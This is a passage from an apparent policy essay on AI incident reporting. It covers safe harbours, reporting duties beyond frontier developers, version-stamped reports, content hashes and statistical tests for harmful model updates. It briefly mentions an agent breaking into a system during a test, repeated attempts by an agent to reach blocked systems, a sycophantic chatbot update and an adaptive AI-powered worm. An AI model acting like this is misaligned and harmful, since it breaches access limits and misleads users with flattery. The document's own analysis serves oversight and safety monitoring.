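2. Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events.
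4. Make it easier to establish whose AI agent took an action.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons with other developers.

The 2026 Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, and under California's definition it was closer to a near miss than to a reportable harm. Near misses are valuable because they are more common than harms and a company can learn from them without anyone getting hurt. But their number is also a problem, since an agent that tries to get into a blocked system a thousand times a day could produce a thousand of them. The federal definition depends on whether a risk was "reasonably foreseeable", so two companies with identical logs might report very different totals. A workable rule would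 probably need to list specific events, as US car regulators do with their 30-second window before a crash.

Independent investigations would fill a gap in the EU rules, which don't require an outside investigation. A company that chooses its investigator and sets the terms can decide which logs to share. OpenAI allowed outside researchers to investigate the Hugging Face incident, but GovAI says the limited scope of such voluntary investigations left important questions unanswered.

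The seventh repair resembles the regulator's follow-up to Tesla's 2023 recall, which checked whether an over-the-air update had worked. Without such a check, an AI company could report an incident, announce a fix and replace the model again before anyone had tested the fix.

GovAI's list doesn't include usage figures, so that gap in the rules would remain.

### Would protection from liability produce better reports?

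A candid report can be used in court against the company that wrote it. Hoefer points out that a good report may explain what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. So a lawyer will advise the company to write as little as possible.

Medicine faced the same problem in 1964, when British ministers promised never to use yellow cards to discipline doctors. Gailmard and colleagues recommend protecting companies that report promptly and openly, except in cases of wilful negligence or misconduct.

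Unlike these precedents, an AI safe harbour would protect the company that built the product and profits from it. The yellow card promise protected doctors who usually had no financial interest in the drug, and the aviation scheme mainly attracts reports from individual pilots and other staff. If the protection is too broad, a company could report a fault to avoid a penalty and then do little about it. Linking protection to GovAI's seventh repair would reduce that risk, because a company that failed to carry out the fix would lose its protection.

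The White House's November advice may also achieve less than companies hope. It concerns action by federal agencies and doesn't stop injured people from suing, so a company that fears lawsuits more than regulators will still have a reason to keep its reports vague. The 12-month limit may discourage companies from describing a failure in detail, because the protection could end before the matter is closed.

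### Beyond the frontier developers

The state laws apply only to developers of the largest models, identified mainly by the computing power used in training. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that this is the wrong test for AI agents. A small model that can move money or control a computer may do more damage than a large one that only answers questions. They would consider how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it has.

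In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can run on their own computers could power a worm (a program that copies itself from device to device) that adapts as it spreads. A reporting law for frontier developers might never apply to such an attack, because no frontier developer has to be involved.

Once someone downloads an open-weight model, its developer can't see conversations with that copy, so it can't report what goes wrong in them. Matias and Zhang conclude that reporting duties should extend along the whole supply chain, from the developer to the companies that host the model and the businesses that build products with it. They also want reporting to be cheap, because they think the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid it.

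Reporting duties can burden small organisations. A dental practice with a booking chatbot, for example, can't employ a safety team. Gailmard and colleagues suggest matching duties to an organisation's size, technical skill and access to the model's outputs. They would also send reports through existing systems where possible, so that a failure in an AI medical device is reported to the FDA and one in an aircraft to the aviation authorities. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to revise their thresholds and, if necessary, to replace computing power with another measure, such as the number of users.

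Small organisations may also hold better evidence than frontier developers' customers do. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own servers can keep the exact weights, system prompt and filters that produced a harmful answer, and it may have the injured patient's medical records. The RAISE Act does not require it to report any of this.

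## 2025 to 2026: proposals for reports tied to a model version

Unlike a hospital with its own model, someone who uses a company's chatbot usually can't record which version gave a harmful answer, and regulators don't receive usage figures for each version. An invented example shows why both matter. A provider is partway through an update, and over one month it receives these reports of dangerous medical advice:

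| Version | Conversations | Reports | Reports per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (old) | 8 million | 40 | 5 |
| B (new) | 2 million | 24 | 12 |
| Both | 10 million | 64 | 6.4 |

If the rate was 5 per million before the update, the pooled rate rises to 6.4, which a little publicity could explain. Pooling hides that version B's rate is 2.4 times version A's (95% confidence interval about 1.4 to 4.0). To see this, the provider needs the version on every report and the number of conversations for each version.

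### Getting the version onto the report

Sidhu and colleagues drafted a template for reports to an outside body. Reporters say whether they are sending an initial, follow-up or final report, and the receiving body gives each incident a number that links its reports. Reporters must name the model and version of every system that may have contributed. They can mark a date as estimated or unknown, but they can't do this for a version. Most members of the public would have to guess the version, because chatbots don't show which snapshot they use.

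The template fills in only the submission date automatically. A provider could also fill in the model version automatically. Its servers select particular weights, a system prompt and filters for each answer, so they could store a short code for that combination and attach it when the user presses "report". Any conversation the user copies or exports would also need to include the code, since some people will complain to a regulator or a journalist rather than to the provider.

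Asking users to pick the version from a list would be much worse. Suppose a quarter of them choose the wrong one. Ten of A's 40 reports are then counted under B, and six of B's 24 are counted under A. A ends up with 36 reports, or 4.5 per million, and B with 28, or 14 per million. B's rate appears to be 3.1 times A's instead of 2.4 times.

Here the random labelling errors exaggerate the difference between A and B, although such errors often make two groups look more alike. This happens because the conversation counts are still correct while A, which has more reports, loses more of them than it gains. If B were as safe as A, the same errors would make B look more than twice as dangerous. Later in the release, when B handles 8 million conversations and A only 2 million, the bias reverses. B's true ratio of 2.4 would then appear as about 0.6, and the provider might conclude that the update had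 made the chatbot safer.

### Content hashes

A version code is most useful if nobody can reuse it for a different system. One way to ensure this is to use a content hash, a short code that software calculates from a file's contents and that changes if even one character changes. Abraham and Bucknall found that, of nine AI providers and seven hosting companies, only the host Replicate identified each deployment by a hash and kept old deployments available. Someone who recorded the hash could later check whether Replicate was serving an identical copy.

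According to Replicate's *Model versions*, a new version can result from retraining, a bug fix in the source code or an update to software the model depends on. The hash can therefore cover more than the weights. The arrangement probably doesn't extend to every model, because Replicate promises in *official models* to keep one group of models up to date with the latest version. This is convenient for customers but unhelpful for someone investigating an old answer.

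A single hash for the whole system shows that something changed, but not what. Correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt changes the hash as completely as replacing the weights does. A better stamp would contain separate hashes for the weights, system prompt, filters, routing rules and serving software, so that an investigator could see which parts two versions share. The provider would need to hash the system prompt without details such as today's date, which would otherwise create a new version every day.

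The provider can publish these hashes without revealing a secret prompt. Outsiders still have to trust that it calculated them from the files its servers were using, unless it also offers the hardware attestation that Cai and colleagues recommended.

### Which changes a provider should announce

Current rules often depend on whether a change is "material" or "substantial", but set no threshold for how much the system's behaviour has to change. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead.

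| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or in refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a set threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a part such as the system prompt, a filter, retrieval, routing, tools or computing per answer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

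The paper offers its numerical thresholds only as illustrations, and real ones would be hard to choose. A low drift threshold would trigger a notice for every harmless change of tone, while a high one could miss a small change to advice about medicine doses.

The component trigger is the most useful for tracing harm because it doesn't require anyone to predict whether a change will matter. It would have applied to the shorter reasoning time and the limit on answer length, two of the three changes that made Claude Code worse in 2026. OpenAI's sycophantic update of 2025 changed the weights, so it would have had to set off one of the other triggers. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and an official set of safety tests might not have had one either. The drift trigger might have worked, since flattery alters the wording of many answers.

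None of the triggers helps at the time of a change if the provider doesn't know about it. Nobody at Anthropic could have announced the 2025 serving faults when they began, and an employee who bypasses review to alter Grok's prompt is unlikely to file a notice. Automatic hashes would help with unreported prompt edits, because the prompt's hash would change even if nobody filed a notice.

Providers who know the test prompts could also game the triggers by keeping the answers to those prompts stable while the system changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest replacing the tests regularly or giving secret tests to qualified outsiders, though they accept that neither would fully prevent gaming. Outsiders also need permission to test, so the proposal includes legal protection for researchers who benchmark a model in good faith, explain their methods and notify the provider.

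### Estimating use from outside

B's 24 reports would mean little without the figure of 2 million conversations. Researchers outside the companies seldom have such figures. Self-driving cars are an exception, because companies that test them in California must report the miles driven. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, used those mileage figures to study 75 incidents from the news. They had no equivalent for deepfakes, so they relied on how many people had starred eight open-source projects on the software site GitHub, which is a weak measure of use. They concluded that statistical models weren't enough to judge the state of a risk and that panels of experts should do so with the models' help.

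Mengesha and colleagues first define their question by specifying who is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which event counts, and over what period. If the plausible range for harm or exposure spans more than a factor of 100, they give no estimate.

Their main example is the self-harm conversations they also looked for in the AI Incident Database. This time they estimated the totals from OpenAI's figures and web traffic.

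| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | Down by 44% |

On these estimates, the average conversation became safer while the total number of harmful responses grew. The estimates are very uncertain. The researchers ran a simulation in which each harm figure could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure figure by a factor of 1.5. Exposure rose and harm per conversation did not in 58.6% of runs, both rose in 9.8%, and the remaining 31.6% could not be classified.

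The simulation wrongly treated harm and exposure as independent. The researchers estimated harm by multiplying the number of conversations by an assumed share of bad responses, which was 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The fall in harm per conversation therefore comes almost entirely from those three percentages. Mengesha and colleagues based them on OpenAI's tests of its own models on difficult conversations, then applied them to every company's chatbots. An error in the number of users would have little effect on the trend, but the trend could be badly wrong if other companies' chatbots didn't improve as OpenAI's did.

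The percentages also changed in steps, first when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and again when OpenAI updated GPT-5. A yearly average obscures both changes. If OpenAI published the number of relevant conversations and the share of bad responses for each model snapshot, nobody would need to reconstruct the trend from web traffic and surveys.

### Checking after every report

A provider with version labels and usage figures could compare A with B at the end of the month, but many more people might be harmed by then. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) developed tests for finding groups of people whom a system harms disproportionately. An analyst can update these tests after each report, and the same mathematics works if the group is everyone who used a particular version.

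The analyst compares the version's share of reports with its share of conversations. Version B has 20% of the conversations and 37.5% of the reports. One of the tests treats this comparison as a series of bets against the assumption that B has no excess of reports. The analyst starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each report:

if the report is about B: stake × [1 + λ(1 − βμ)]

if it is about another version: stake × [1 − λβμ]

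Here μ is B's share of conversations, and β is the excess of reports the analyst will tolerate, where β = 1 means no excess. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. Dai and colleagues adjust λ after every report, but a fixed value of 1 is easier to follow.

With μ at 0.2 and β at 1, each report about B multiplies the stake by 1.8 and each report about A multiplies it by 0.8. If B attracts no more than its fair share of reports, the stake doesn't grow on average, because 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. After 24 reports about B and 40 about A, it stands at:

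1.8²⁴ × 0.8⁴⁰ ≈ 178

If B has no excess, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often the analyst checks the data. The stake reached 178, which is a clear signal. If the two kinds of report had arrived in an even mixture, the stake would have reached 20 after fewer than 40 reports. An analyst who watches six versions at once needs a threshold of 120, which B's stake also exceeds.

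Like MaxSPRT, the test used for vaccines, this method allows repeated checks, but it requires only each version's share of use, not the expected number of harms. During a gradual release that share changes daily, so the analyst has to use the share on the day of the conversation. The basic method also assumes that reports are independent, which is doubtful after publicity.

Dai and colleagues tried the tests on reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination. They compared 29 groups defined by age and sex, allowed a 10% chance of any false alarm, and looked for groups with more than twice their expected share of reports. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. When they raised the threshold from two to three times the expected share, the dates moved to 5 April and 15 May.

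These results are encouraging, but the researchers already knew which condition and which patients to look for. Doctors' accounts of individual cases had first raised the suspicion of myocarditis. The speed of detection also depended on the order in which the reports arrived. When the researchers shuffled the reports 100 times, the betting test raised an alarm by the hundredth report in only about 80 of the shuffles.

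### Spotting a trend in public posts

Some harms appear in public posts before anyone files a report. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or companionship began to rise almost as soon as OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The paper found that its own monitoring method could have detected the rise by October 2024, about six months before the sycophantic update made such problems widely known.

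An emotional attachment to a chatbot isn't necessarily harmful. The forum also provides no denominator for calculating a rate. People post selectively, and Reddit's users are not typical of ChatGPT's. The posts rarely identify a model snapshot. The analysis of the three years allowed the trend to change direction only at the dates of twelve major releases, so it could not have linked a rise to an unannounced update between two releases.

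### If users of the new version complain more readily

A version stamp and good usage figures don't solve a long-standing problem with voluntary reports, which is that some users are more likely to report harm than others. Suppose B's early users are enthusiasts who are twice as likely to report a given harm. The ratio of 2.4 in reports would then correspond to a ratio of only 1.2 in harm. With the original margin of error, the harm ratio could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.0, so B might not be more dangerous.

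Dai, Gradu and colleagues' method can allow for this if the analyst sets a limit on it. If B's users report at most *b* times as readily as the average user, and B has at least β times its expected share of reports, then its harm rate is at least β/*b* times the average. When the analyst sets β to 1.5 to allow for reporting at 1.5 times the average, the earlier signal disappears, because the stake reaches only about 2.3 even with the best fixed value of λ. The case against B therefore depends on an assumption about its users that the analyst can't test using the reports.

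A random staged release can remove much of the doubt. The provider's software randomly assigns a fifth of accounts to B, keeps each account on the same version, and doesn't tell users which one they have. On average, the two groups contain the same mix of enthusiasts and occasional users, read the same news stories, and have the same report button. The share of harms they report should be about equal, so it cancels when the provider divides B's rate by A's. Harms that would have happened anyway should also be about equally common in both groups, so they cancel when the provider subtracts A's rate from B's.

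Two weaknesses remain. If B's mistakes are more obvious than A's, its users will report a larger share of them even though they don't know which version they have. Users may also notice that the chatbot's style has changed, as New Zealand's patients noticed their new thyroid tablets, and start looking for faults. To hide the version from users, the stamp on each answer should be a random-looking code that only the provider and the regulator can match to a version.

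The release must also be large enough. If only 1% of the 10 million conversations went to B, the provider would expect about one report at B's rate and half a report at A's, which is too few to tell the two rates apart. A small first stage can catch frequent failures, but rare ones may not show up until millions of people have used the new version.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends limited releases with stopping rules that the organisation sets in advance. For version B, the rule might be to return all users to version A when the stake reaches 20. Setting the rule in advance is useful because a company that has just announced a new model will be tempted to explain away the first bad figures.

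### Searching conversation logs

Providers don't have to wait for reports. They can search their own logs, which is the closest equivalent to active surveillance of health records.

OpenAI has published some figures from such searches. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it said in October 2025 that around 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 850 million weekly users at the end of that year, this would be nearly 1.3 million people a week. The figure counts everyone who had such a conversation, whether or not the chatbot harmed them.

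Anthropic's system Clio sorts a batch of conversations into clusters of similar ones, and a Claude model labels each cluster. Dai, Raji and colleagues point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) that this can reveal unexpected uses but provides different information from reports by people who think something went wrong. A conversation in which a chatbot gives the wrong dose may look like any other medical conversation in the log, but a patient who became ill after taking that dose can report the harm.

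The detectors can also mislead. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) warns that they measure the AI's behaviour rather than psychological harm to users, and that researchers still need independent information about what happened to people to link the two. One of its detectors may have counted fictional narration as the model's own behaviour. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) adds that averages can hide differences between groups. For example, longer sessions may reflect healthy interest among adults but dependence among adolescents.

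To compare versions, the provider should run the same detector on both. If it replaces the detector in the same week as the chatbot, a rise in harmful conversations may only mean that the new detector finds more of them. People should also check samples from both versions, because the detector may be worse at recognising problems in the new version's style of writing.

Logs and reports are more useful together. Suppose a search of the logs finds that 4% of harmful conversations with A led to a report, compared with 8% of those with B. A's 40 reports represent 1,000 harms in 8 million conversations, or 125 per million. B's 24 reports represent 300 harms in 2 million conversations, or 150 per million. This gives the corrected ratio of 1.2 without any assumption about how likely B's users were to report harm. Researchers used health records in much the same way to measure under-reporting of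 vaccine reactions. The correction covers only harms that the search can recognise.

The best evidence that automatic monitoring misses incidents is *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the source of the 38% figure that Sidhu and colleagues cite. The study examined Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Among the generative AI incidents, 11.0% of those reported by automatic monitors were false alarms, compared with 6.6% of those reported by people.

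Most of the incidents were slowdowns, outages or failed deployments, so 38% is not the share of harmful answers that monitors miss. In a closer study of severe incidents, only 14.5% involved bad output, such as poor answers or a faulty content filter. But users often discovered those cases, according to the researchers. An automatic check that confirms a server is running won't detect that a model's medical advice has become dangerous.

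### Too many versions to count

If a provider changes something every week, each version may have only a handful of reports. Investigators had the same problem when they split drug reports by manufacturing lot. Separate hashes for each component would let analysts group versions that share a component, much as vaccine researchers grouped batches that shared a production step.

Suppose a provider runs four combinations of old and new weights with an old and a new filter, and each handles a million conversations.

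| Weights | Filter | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 5 |
| Old | New | 11 |
| New | Old | 4 |
| New | New | 12 |

Each version has few reports. Of the two versions with the old weights, the one with the new filter has 2.2 times as many reports as the one with the old filter, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 6.3. Grouping the versions by filter gives 9 reports for the old filter and 23 for the new one, a ratio of 2.6 with a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 5.5. Grouping them by weights gives 16 reports each for the old and new weights. The provider should therefore investigate the filter first.

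Grouping reports by component works only if the components change separately. If new weights and a new filter always arrive together, analysts can't tell from the reports which one caused a problem. Grouping can also hide a fault that occurs only in one combination, such as a filter that fails to recognise the new model's phrasing.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) supports a cautious version of this approach, although it is about testing rather than harm reports. After an update, evaluators can often reuse task definitions, scoring methods and evidence about unchanged parts. If the update materially changed the system, they need new evidence about its outputs. Old reports can similarly help investigators decide where to look for a fault in a new version, but they can't show how often the fault now occurs.

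### Confidential usage figures

Providers may be unwilling to publish conversation counts, but comparing two versions doesn't require them. If the provider says only that A handled 80% of conversations and B 20%, anyone with the reports can calculate that B had (24 ÷ 20) ÷ (40 ÷ 80) = 2.4 times as many reports per conversation as A. The betting test also needs only these shares.

Shares aren't enough to judge the scale of the problem. The ratio would be the same with 10 million conversations or 10 billion, but 64 reports would be far more alarming with 10 million. A published range, such as "between 5 and 20 million", would probably give outsiders enough information without revealing exact sales.

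### Providers as their own investigators

The company that holds the logs also has the most to lose from the results, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Dai, Raji and colleagues accept that a provider is best placed to act on reports, since it can see when each update happened, gather more data and fix the fault. It can also ignore what it finds. An outside organisation may have little information beyond the reports and can't fix the system, but it can pressure the company through the press or the courts.

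Outside groups have had mixed success in using collected reports to bring about change. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, collected reports of YouTube videos that people regretted watching, and found that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for them. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result. A project that collected pay data from rideshare drivers led directly to new legislation.

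The rules for handling complaints matter too. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. Academics have found worrying patterns across these complaints, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no case in which such patterns led to further enforcement or legislation. A regulator that forwarded each AI report to the provider and then closed the file could easily fail to act on patterns in the same way.

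*The Watchtower Imperative* calls for evaluators who are financially independent of the companies that deploy AI, because evaluators who depend on those companies for money share their conflict of interest. An outside centre could remain independent without copying everyone's conversations if AI providers ran its searches on their own logs and returned only totals, as insurers do in the FDA's Sentinel system.

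Sentinel's insurers don't make the drugs under investigation, but an AI provider would be searching for faults in its own product. An auditor could check the search by holding test conversations through ordinary accounts, including some in which the chatbot gives a harmful answer, and then seeing whether the totals include them. Hospitals and other business customers could provide a second check. In one of Dai, Raji and colleagues' examples, a hospital collects doctors' corrections to notes written by an outside company's AI tool. The hospital can influence the supplier because it pays for the product, and it can compare the notes with what happened to the patients.
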